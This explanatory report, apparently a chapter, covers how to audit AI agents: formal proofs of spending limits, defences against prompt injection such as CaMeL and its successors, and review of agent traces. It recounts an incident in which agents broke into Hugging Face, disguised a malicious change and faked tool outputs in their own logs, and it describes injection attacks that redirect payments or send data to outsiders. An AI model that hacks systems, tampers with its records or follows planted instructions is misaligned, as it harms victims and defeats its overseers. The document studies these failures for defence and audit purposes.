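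An auditor still has to find out what has been proved about a "verified" product. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy written in Lean. A script rejects any of the system's theorems that depend on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. An auditor could run a similar script in minutes and spend the rest of her time on the specification and assumptions, which Lean can't check against the real world.

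### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has that property. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

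The refund limit shows why. For any program Q, someone could write a new program that runs Q to the end and then refunds £300. The new program breaks the limit only if Q finishes. An algorithm that could check every program against the limit could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem concerns a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular refund program respects the limit. It doesn't apply to systems with a finite number of states, whose states a computer can in principle check one by one, or to languages too restricted to express every program. It also allows tools that err in only one direction, for example by rejecting some safe programs but never accepting an unsafe one.

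The obstacles to proving properties of a language model are its size and the lack of a specification. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such proofs, because the model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and the surrounding software limits the number of tokens.

### Proofs about the neural network

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares tools for verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that eleven teams entered the latest round. Many of the tasks concern robustness. A tool receives an image classifier, an image and a small range of permitted changes to the pixels. It must prove that no change in that range alters the classifier's answer, or find one that does. Other tasks require an output to stay within set bounds or to rise when an input rises.

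Many verification tools start with the range of permitted inputs and calculate, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce. If the final range excludes every wrong answer, the property holds. Otherwise the tool divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again, which can take a very long time.

The table compares some of the competition's networks with the smallest and largest language models in the LEANGUARD tests.

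| Network | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | About 4,000 |
| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 |
| Two vision transformers | Classifying small images | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | General language model | 800 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General language model | 27 billion |

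The competition included VGGNet16 as a challenge, so its presence doesn't show that any tool proved much about it. The vision transformers are a better comparison because they share their basic architecture with language models. Their designers kept them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. Even the smaller Qwen model has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as these vision transformers.

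Verification tools can fail to reach an answer even for ordinary image classifiers. One competition task draws on a trial in which α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions. It ran out of time on 2,994, including 14% of the questions about one network. The tools can also contain bugs, so the organisers include problems with known answers and deduct 150 points for a wrong result, while awarding 10 for a correct one.

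The sentence classifier shows how hard it is to write a specification for language. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways, and a larger model converted every version into a list of 30 numbers. The verification tool has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. The proof doesn't cover the larger model, and another rewording could fall outside the box. For the refund agent, nobody has defined which e-mails count as slight variations of an honest complaint. The retailer's auditor couldn't run these tools on the rented model anyway, because she doesn't have its weights.

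### Checks between the model and its tools

A proof about the software surrounding a language model only has to show that a forbidden request never reaches the tool, which doesn't require predicting what the model will request. A policy engine is the part of that software that compares each tool call with written rules and allows or blocks it.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools and includes a policy engine. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. The rules are written in Cedar, a language that AWS designed without loops or stateful operations so that software can analyse the rules.

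The analysis translates the rules into formulas and looks for mistakes. In one example, a rule permits refunds below $100 to gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 to gold and platinum customers. The analysis detects that the second rule cancels the first. It can also compare two versions of the rules and list the actions that the new version permits more freely, which nobody can do for a reworded system prompt.

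The analysis can't detect a rule that is consistent but wrong. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would block a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless, but an analysis of the rule alone would not detect it.

The guarantees from proofs about rules also depend on the program that applies the rules. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) points out that Cedar's formal guarantees apply to a model written in Lean, and that random tests check whether the program customers run matches this model. The paper's method instead generates the enforcement program from the specification and proves that the two match, but its rule language can express less than Cedar's.

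LEANGUARD runs the same Lean code that Sankar and colleagues proved correct. Its rules can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. It takes facts from the company's own records, so an e-mail claiming that the customer has agreed doesn't count as agreement. If a necessary fact is missing, LEANGUARD blocks the call. The main theorem states that every call LEANGUARD allows satisfies the formal policy.

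Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD on simulated customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. Without it, agents built on five models executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids. With it, they executed none, as the theorem predicts. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LEANGUARD explained its refusals to the agent, but the drop was not significant.

Results on a second benchmark were less favourable. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything, so every task that required a change failed. That restriction probably also explains much of the drop in successful injections.

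A policy engine controls only the calls that pass through it. If the refund agent's code also holds the payment password, the agent can bypass the engine. The retailer therefore has to give the password to the engine alone and block all other connections to the payment software. Engineers can also specify and verify this isolation, and AWS reports using automated reasoning on access policies and network configurations. The auditor should still try to reach the payment software directly on the live network.

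### Proving the £200 limit

The retailer can now put a short program in front of the payment software. For each request r, the program follows one rule:

if amount(r) ≤ £200 or approved(r), pay r; otherwise, reject r

The specification is that every paid request either is for at most £200 or has an approval. Only one branch of the program pays, and the program enters that branch only when this condition is true. Every payment therefore meets the specification. The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it holds for any model, any instructions and any attack e-mail.

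The assumptions need more work than the proof. Every payment has to go through the program, and the amount it checks must be the amount the customer receives, in the same currency and units. The live system has to run the verified version, and the agent must not be able to create or reuse an approval. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to an exact request and accepts it only once.

Fifty fraudulent refunds of £200 each satisfy the specification and cost the retailer £10,000. To limit the total, the program can keep a running sum T of the unapproved refunds it has paid that day. It pays an unapproved amount a only if a is positive and T + a is at most a daily limit L, and then adds a to T. T starts the day at zero, which is within the limit, and the check ensures that each payment keeps it there. By induction, T never exceeds L, however many requests arrive.

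This proof depends on the program rejecting negative amounts, because a "refund" of −£1,000 would make room for another £1,000 of fraud. The program must also finish handling one request before checking the next, or the penetration tester's two simultaneous requests could both pass. Cedar has no stateful operations, so a retailer using it would need other software to keep the running total, and the proof would have to cover that software too.

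Choosing the daily refund limit, L, is harder than enforcing it. Suppose honest customers receive 2,000 refunds a day averaging £30, or £60,000 in total, and the retailer sets L at £70,000 to allow for busy days. On an average day, 50 false claims for £200 each could still obtain £10,000 without exceeding the limit.

| Rules for unapproved refunds | Possible loss |
|---|---|
| At most £200 per refund | £10,000 |
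| The same, plus at most £400 per customer | £400 from one account, or £10,000 from 25 accounts |
| The same, plus at most £70,000 a day in total | Still £10,000 on an average day |

The daily limit is worthwhile because it would stop a theft of £100,000, but it doesn't distinguish fraudulent claims from honest ones. If fraudsters use up the spare £10,000 on a busy morning, the program will send honest customers' afternoon claims for approval.

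The retailer would prefer to prove that every refund is deserved, but a proof needs a condition that software can evaluate, and the order database doesn't record whether a kettle lid arrived cracked. The retailer can specify substitute conditions, such as a delivered order, a claim within 30 days and an attached photograph. A proof can then show that the agent never pays a refund without a photograph, but it can't show that the photograph is of the kettle the customer received.

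Sankar and colleagues could formalise only the parts of the written policies that software could enforce at a tool call. A judge model that checked conversations against the full policies found violations in 9.7% of them without LEANGUARD and 6.5% with LEANGUARD and its explanations. These rates are approximate, but they suggest that an agent can satisfy every formal rule and still break the policy.

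### How CaMeL limits the influence of untrusted text

Limits on payments restrict what an attacker can gain. An agent's designers can also restrict which of its decisions untrusted text can affect. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, develops an earlier proposal by Willison for separating these roles between two language models. In the refund agent it might work like this:

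1. A planning model receives only the retailer's instruction to handle the next e-mail, without seeing the e-mail itself. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that extracts the order number and complaint, looks up the order, pays a refund if the policy allows and sends a reply.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the e-mail, the interpreter sends the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an order number, which the planning model doesn't see.
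4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Any value calculated from it carries the labels forward.
5. Before each tool call, a security policy examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or blocks the call.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls in its plan, and only trusted information determines the plan. If the plan has no step for sending the customer list, an e-mail asking for it cannot make the agent send it. But untrusted text can still influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, so a lie about a cracked lid can lead to a refund. Untrusted text can also supply false values, such as another customer's order number, which the security policies have to catch.

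The policies can also block legitimate work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, using GPT-5.2. It completed 32 of 48 runs without the policies and 18 with them. The sample is small, but a second model showed a similar drop, from 34 to 18. Some tasks require passing information from an untrusted file to the payment tool, which the policies are meant to prevent.

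Separating the two models can also reduce task success. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL without security policies to each agent in a multi-agent system. On one benchmark, task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The planning model must write its program before seeing any results, so it can't adapt when a tool returns something unexpected.

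### What CaMeL's successors add

Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL, which has no formal proof that its label tracking is sound. For example, CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a secret causes the program to skip a change, the variable keeps its public label, even though its value now reveals something about the secret.

LLMbda is a small programming language with a security guarantee proved in Lean. Unless a program explicitly approves an exception, changing its untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of its trusted results, though it can affect whether the program finishes. The guarantee doesn't require the language model to behave well. It applies to the software in use because the verified interpreter also runs the agent.

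An agent written in LLMbda completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs that faced one. The agent's planning model could approve exceptions in advance, and both successful attacks used one. The user had told the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file. Blocking the exception stopped the attack but made the legitimate task impossible. Garby and colleagues report that other systems fail on similar cases, and regard this as a limit of tracking where data came from. The refund agent has the same problem, because its job is to act on what customers write.

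CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the applicant database reached the messaging agent along with the summary. That agent treated everything it received as a trusted request, so it also e-mailed the data to an outsider. Each agent followed its own plan, but the hidden instruction had become part of the messaging agent's plan.

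The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with 949 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so the design of the channels is better evidence of security than the lack of successful attacks. On the benchmark where CaMeL had lowered the score by 21.6 points, multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 on average.

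### How the number of states grows

One way to verify a system of several agents is to examine every combination of their states. Ten agents with 20 states each have up to 20¹⁰ joint states, or about 10¹³. A computer checking a million a second would need nearly four months. An eleventh agent would extend this to more than six years. Verification programs called model checkers can often examine many states together, but as agents are added, the number of joint states eventually becomes too large for these programs too.

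Abstraction makes the problem smaller by discarding details. If the auditor records only whether each component has received untrusted text, each component has two states and the whole system has 1,024. A proof about the abstract system also holds for the real one if the abstract system can do everything the real one can. If it can also do things the real system can't, some alarms will be false. If it omits something the real system does, such as retrying a payment after a timeout, the proof may miss a violation.

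*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks CaMeL's plans before they run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had warned that Python features such as variables whose types can change make programs hard to analyse. CaMeLoT avoids much of this difficulty through abstraction, keeping only the order of the tool calls, the branches and the sources of the data. A model checker then looks for a path that breaks a rule, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network before anyone has approved it. If it finds one, the planning model receives the path and tries to repair the plan.

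CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, which keeps the number of states finite. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that this can block safe plans. Their labels can also block safe plans. One of their rules forbids a payment whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. If the retailer applied this rule unchanged to refunds, CaMeLoT would reject every plan that starts from a customer's order number, even if a later step checked that number against the customer's account.

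The program that enforces the £200 limit avoids the problem of state growth. Its proof holds for any request, so auditors don't need to examine the agents that send the requests. If all 400 of the retailer's agents pay refunds through that program, the same proof covers them all.

### The case for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues argue for proofs about much more powerful AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that supplies evidence that the AI meets the specification. Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and they expect some AI systems to become at least as critical. Above some level of risk or capability, they want developers to have to show that a system is safe. People could then object to the system's use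 before an outsider had found a dangerous failure.

One objection is that the guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the world is. For the refund agent, that model would have to describe customers, couriers and broken kettles, and only observation can show whether it is accurate. Another objection is that many harms have no usable specification. If "deserved" is too vague for a refund, "acceptable effects" will be harder to define for an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company. A third, based on the competition results, is that current tools can't verify networks anywhere near the size of a language model.

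Supporters can answer that engineers already rely on imperfect models to certify aircraft and power stations. A guarantee may also cover only the worst outcomes, and it may apply to the software around an AI instead of its neural network. The refund limit is a small example of such a guarantee.

Whether a proof can limit the harm an agent does depends on whether that harm has to pass through something software can control. A retailer's money leaves through its payment system, so a proof can limit the loss. If an agent harms people through what it tells them, the harmful messages use the same channel as the helpful ones, so a check would have to judge their meaning. The evidence from agents so far supports guarantees for harms that software can control in this way, but not for open-ended behaviour.

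### What AI-written proofs change

AI is making the technical work of verification easier. A team at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the tool that came second in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months, with the coding agent Claude Code doing most of the work. AI-written proofs are also easier to trust than most other AI-written text, because a checker such as Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

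Language models can also draft specifications. Sankar and colleagues used an automated drafting tool to turn their benchmark's written policies into Lean, then reviewed and corrected the results by hand. The final version had 45 rules in 583 lines. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents, and critics return the rules for revision until they meet a set standard. AWS offers a similar service.

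These checks can catch rules that contradict each other or refer to tools that don't exist, but they can't establish what the company meant. Even after human review, two of LEANGUARD's rules were stricter than the policies they came from, and those two accounted for 164 blocked calls in the tests.

Automatic repair has the same limitation. LEANGUARD can search for a small change to a blocked call and prove that the policy allows the new version. In a replay of 252 calls blocked because of their inputs, it repaired 88, typically in about two milliseconds. If the refund agent requested £250, a repair might reduce the amount to £200 to satisfy the limit, but a customer owed £250 would lose £50. To prevent this, somebody has to specify which changes preserve the purpose of the request.

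Specification therefore remains the main limit, and easier drafting may lengthen the queue of rules to review. The reviewers need to know the business, but not all of them need to know Lean. An auditor can turn each rule into a few borderline cases and ask the agent's owner to decide them. The retailer's head of customer service can decide whether a refund of exactly £200 should require approval, even though she probably can't read the proof.

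## Auditing agents in operation from their logs

Customers will send messages that the head of customer service never considered, even if she decided every borderline case she could think of before launch. An auditor can read the agent's traces to see how it handled them. Reading traces also continues to provide evidence after a new model version or a reworded instruction has invalidated the pre-launch audit.

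An audit can go out of date even if nobody changes the agent, because the agent's work can change. OpenAI reports an example from the cybersecurity benchmark that its agents were attempting when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An agent that has behaved well may behave differently when it can't finish a task. The refund agent might pass every test and then start inventing answers when the order search breaks down.

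### What a trace has to record

A reviewer should be able to reconstruct a disputed refund from its trace without having to ask anyone what happened.

| Record | What it holds for the refund agent | What a reviewer can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent, the account it used and the customer it was serving | Which of the 400 agents paid the refund |
| Versions | The exact model, instructions, tool descriptions and permissions | Whether the agent now running has the same fault |
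| Inputs | The e-mail, attachments, stored memory and order data, as the model received them | Whether hidden text influenced the model |
| Tool calls | Every request, with its values and the time | The order of events |
| Approvals | Who approved which request, and what they saw | Whether the approval came from a person or an automatic reply |
| Results | What each tool returned, and what the payment software did | Whether any money left |

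The log also needs protection against alteration, including by the agent, which should not have permission to write to it. The logging software can give each entry a hash, a short value calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Anyone trying to hide a change to an entry would have to recalculate every later hash, and the last one would then no longer match a copy stored elsewhere.

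A matching hash shows that an entry hasn't changed since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents made the record of a tool call show output that the real command had not produced. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined. All the reported cases were small, obvious tests. The retailer can guard against false entries by comparing traces with a record that the agent can't reach, such as the payment service's list of refunds.

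### What is often missing

Many organisations don't have traces this complete. Pathlock, which sells software for controlling access to business applications, surveyed organisations and found that 48% couldn't trace an agent's activity from end to end and 52% couldn't verify what agents did in their business systems, according to TechFinitive's *AI moves in milliseconds, rendering check-the-box security audits useless*. Only 13% could investigate a questionable action in real time, and nearly a quarter couldn't reliably investigate one at all. Pathlock benefits if companies worry about these gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance survey found a similar problem, but another vendor commissioned it.

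OpenAI's records had gaps too. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They estimated these from moments when an agent saw the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. Most transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had erased it. The retailer can avoid having to estimate times by recording the time of every tool call.

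### Reviewing a month of traces

At 10,000 messages a day, the refund agent produces 300,000 traces in 30 days. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, so the auditor has to select. A review can proceed in five steps:

1. She reads a few hundred traces chosen at random. This gives an unbiased estimate of how often common faults occur and may reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. It is a poor way to find rare ones. If one trace in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 300 will contain no bad traces 74% of the time.
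2. Ordinary software checks every trace against fixed rules. It might flag a second refund on the same order, a reply containing an address that isn't the customer's, or a series of failed tool calls. Unusually long runs also deserve a flag, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work.
3. A judge model reads every trace with a specific question, such as whether the reply claims a check that never took place. It should quote the relevant passage, explain the problem and rate its severity. The trace may contain an attacker's instructions, so Noumi and colleagues advise giving it to the judge as clearly marked data.
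4. People read the flagged traces and decide which failures are real.
5. The auditor corrects the rules and questions, then runs them again on the same traces.

The last step can change the findings considerably. Wijk and colleagues first searched for deception in general and missed the faked tool outputs. After coming across some examples in follow-up work, they wrote a separate search for tampering, which led them to the 96 transcripts. Even the new search missed several cases they already knew about.

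The auditor can use existing software for some of this work. With Transluce's Docent, a reviewer describes a behaviour in ordinary words, and a model searches the transcripts for it and groups the results. Inspect Scout, which works with logs from AISI's Inspect testing software, can check transcripts with either text patterns or a model. The accuracy of such a tool depends on the model, the question and the traces, so the retailer's auditor has to measure it on refund traces that people have labelled. Judge models agreed fairly well with people in Anthropic's tests of Bloom, but those tests used different transcripts and questions.

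### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose 0.1% of the month's traces are bad, which makes 300. The judge model catches 95% of the bad traces and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

- real failures flagged: 300 × 0.95 = 285
- false alarms: 299,700 × 0.01 = 2,997
- total flags: 3,282

Reading the flags at five minutes each takes about 274 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work for one person. Only about one flag in 12 marks a bad trace, because good traces outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1 and even a fairly accurate judge wrongly flags a small share of the good ones.

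Noumi and colleagues had the same problem when their red-teaming software reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. They estimate that a typical pattern-matching scorer catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies. If 5% of attacks succeed, about six in seven of the successes the scorer reports will be false.

A second judge that reads only the flagged traces can reduce the work. For example, it might keep 80% of the real failures and 10% of the false alarms. A second judge works well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The last row of the table assumes that it repeats the first judge's mistake on 60% of the false alarms and judges the other 40% independently.

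| Screening | Traces to read | Real failures among them | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3,282 | 285 | 274 hours |
| Two judges with independent errors | 528 | 228 | 44 hours |
| Two judges that share many errors | 2,146 | 228 | 179 hours |

Noumi and colleagues warn that two prompts to the same model do not count as two independent judges. They recommend adding a judge from another developer, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. For forbidden refunds, such a rule could check the payment records.

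The second judge also discards 57 real failures. The auditor can estimate how many it discards by reading some of the 2,754 discarded flags, since a sample of 300 should contain about six real failures. The 15 failures that the first judge missed are much harder to find, because they are spread among nearly 297,000 unflagged traces. A random sample of 1,000 of those traces would have a 95% chance of containing none of them.

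A more practical approach is to plant the red team's successful attacks among the traces as known failures, similar to planting flaws in code. If the judge catches 95 out of 100 of them, its true catch rate for failures like these is probably between 89% and 98%.

Traces that the judge can't assess need a separate category, as do attacks whose outcome a testing tool can't determine. Noumi and colleagues point out that a blocked or cut-off response may be a sign that the attack was working. If a safety filter stopped the judge from reading 20% of the bad traces and the auditor counted those as passes, the catch rate would fall from 95% to 76%.

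### How investigators read the Hugging Face transcripts

The investigations of the Hugging Face incident applied these methods to about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't query the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

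On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 280 transcripts, many of them chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators later took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, including some the investigators already had. The investigators repeated the test on the combined set of about 1,300 and traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent. One miss in 100 is consistent with up to about 5% of messages coming from agents outside the set.

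The investigators discovered the faked tool outputs only after receiving the fuller set. The retailer's auditor can run the same check by taking 100 random refunds from the payment service and looking for the trace behind each. A refund without a trace would mean that the log is incomplete or that something other than the agent can pay refunds.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents searched the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators ran out of time to study much of the output from three of the searches.

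The analysis agents made mistakes that went uncorrected for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In the first tracing exercise, they identified who wrote only three of the 15 attack messages. OpenAI identified who wrote six when it searched the same transcripts in more detail.

Wijk and colleagues also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, it described one malicious change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that the agent had disguised the change. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reviewing its own conduct, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers might have given them a second opinion without sending confidential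 transcripts to a competitor.

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it limited the report to 30 verbatim passages of model reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The investigators say that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR said a full investigation that included the causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

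### OpenAI's own investigation

OpenAI ran a separate investigation and brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. OpenAI reviewed the recorded reasoning and outputs of millions of past runs and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased during training. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting almost no model reasoning. Readers therefore have less evidence for checking OpenAI's conclusions than for checking the outside investigators'.

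The two reports also appear to conflict about the logs. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different log from those transcripts, but the reports don't settle the question. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

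OpenAI's records also contained an early warning from 27 June, two weeks before the breach, when a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents using the message board during an evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The monitoring had worked, and the mistake was in the response to the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

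OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a serious warning. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the warning is false. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for, and its report gives no false-alarm rate. The refund agent's judge would raise about 100 false alarms a day, or one every 14 minutes, so the retailer would have to reserve automatic pauses for the most serious kinds of alert.

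### Keeping full traces without keeping too much

Full traces contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and customers often volunteer more than the retailer needs, such as an illness that delayed a return. The log gives attackers another copy of this information to steal and lets managers monitor the staff who approve refunds. UK data protection law requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it, but an auditor can't know in advance which details will matter.

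Restricting who reads the traces solves part of the problem. If the judge model runs under the retailer's control and people open only the flagged traces and a random sample of 300, they see about 1.2% of the month's traces. The system should record who opens each trace.

The retailer can also replace personal details with consistent codes. A reviewer could then see that a reply to customer 9 contained the address of customer 17 without learning either person's name. But the software that replaces these details will miss some in free text, and it may also remove part of a hidden instruction.

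Deleting a customer's data can make a log fail its integrity check if the log's hashes depend on that data. To avoid this, the retailer can store personal text separately and log only a hash calculated from the text and a long random number. Once the retailer deletes the text and the number, nobody can practically use the hash to recover or confirm what the customer wrote, and the rest of the log still passes its check.

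The hardest choice is how long to keep the full text. A 90-day limit would protect customers, but it would have erased the evidence of a January incident that Anthropic did not identify until September. The retailer could delete most text after 90 days and keep flagged traces and a random sample for a year. Some customers' complaints would then stay on file for a year even though the agent had handled them correctly.

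## Who may audit, and how to judge an audit report

An insurer or a customer rarely sees the traces, test results and proofs behind an audit. They usually get a report, or only a certificate, and must decide how far to trust its author. Even in California, which has passed laws on AI auditors, anyone may still sell an AI audit in December 2026. Most of the grading schemes and legal duties so far concern companies that build the most advanced models, so a company that only deploys agents has to adapt them.

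### Four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are true |
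| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view of the system's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
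| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody is using an evasion technique unknown to the scheme's designers |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it can't reveal that staff ignore the written safety policy, because the auditor mostly reads the policy and assumes that staff follow it.

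An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model she examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness or a habit of reporting only favourable results, but a company could still hide an entire training run from her. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying compliance with an arms control treaty.

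In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI was long enough for AAL-2, but length alone doesn't qualify an audit for that level.

The upper levels are out of reach partly because an auditor can't easily prove that she has seen everything. Someone could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, or disable a safety feature with a small change. One proposed remedy is compute accounting, which compares a company's computing power with the uses it reports, so that a large secret training run would leave a gap. Another is to pay staff who report omissions.

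Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information an auditor most needs is often the information a thief would most like to steal. A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else about it, but the technique is still too slow to use at scale. Researchers have also run evaluations that keep both the model and the test questions private, but only on small models that are not in commercial use.

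The conclusion also has to stay true after the tests end, which requires constant monitoring. A simpler alternative is to embed auditors in the company with at least the access of an ordinary employee. US regulators already do something similar at nuclear plants and the largest financial institutions.

### Grading an audit of a company that only deploys agents

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing downstream deployers raises different problems, which they don't directly address. The cost alone rules out applying their approach unchanged to deployers. At their lowest estimate, an AAL-1 audit of each of the retailer's 400 agents would cost $120 million in total, though the refund agent can pay at most £200 at a time without approval.

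The access levels don't fit either. The retailer can easily show an auditor all its own code, which is the kind of access AAL-3 requires. But it may not be able to offer even AAL-1 access to the rented model, because AAL-1 includes switching off the developer's safety filters and querying versions that customers never see. A single grade for the whole agent would overstate the auditor's access to the model or understate the access to the code.

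The upper levels are also designed to catch deception that a retailer has little reason to attempt. A retailer trains no models, so it has no training runs to hide. If it commissions an audit to find its own weaknesses, misleading the auditor would waste its money. It has more reason to deceive the auditor when the report is for an insurer or a large customer, because a clean result is then worth money.

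Brundage and colleagues warn against "portfolio blindness", the mistake of auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. If the retailer had its refund agent audited and then advertised "audited AI", it would encourage customers to make this mistake about its other 399 agents.

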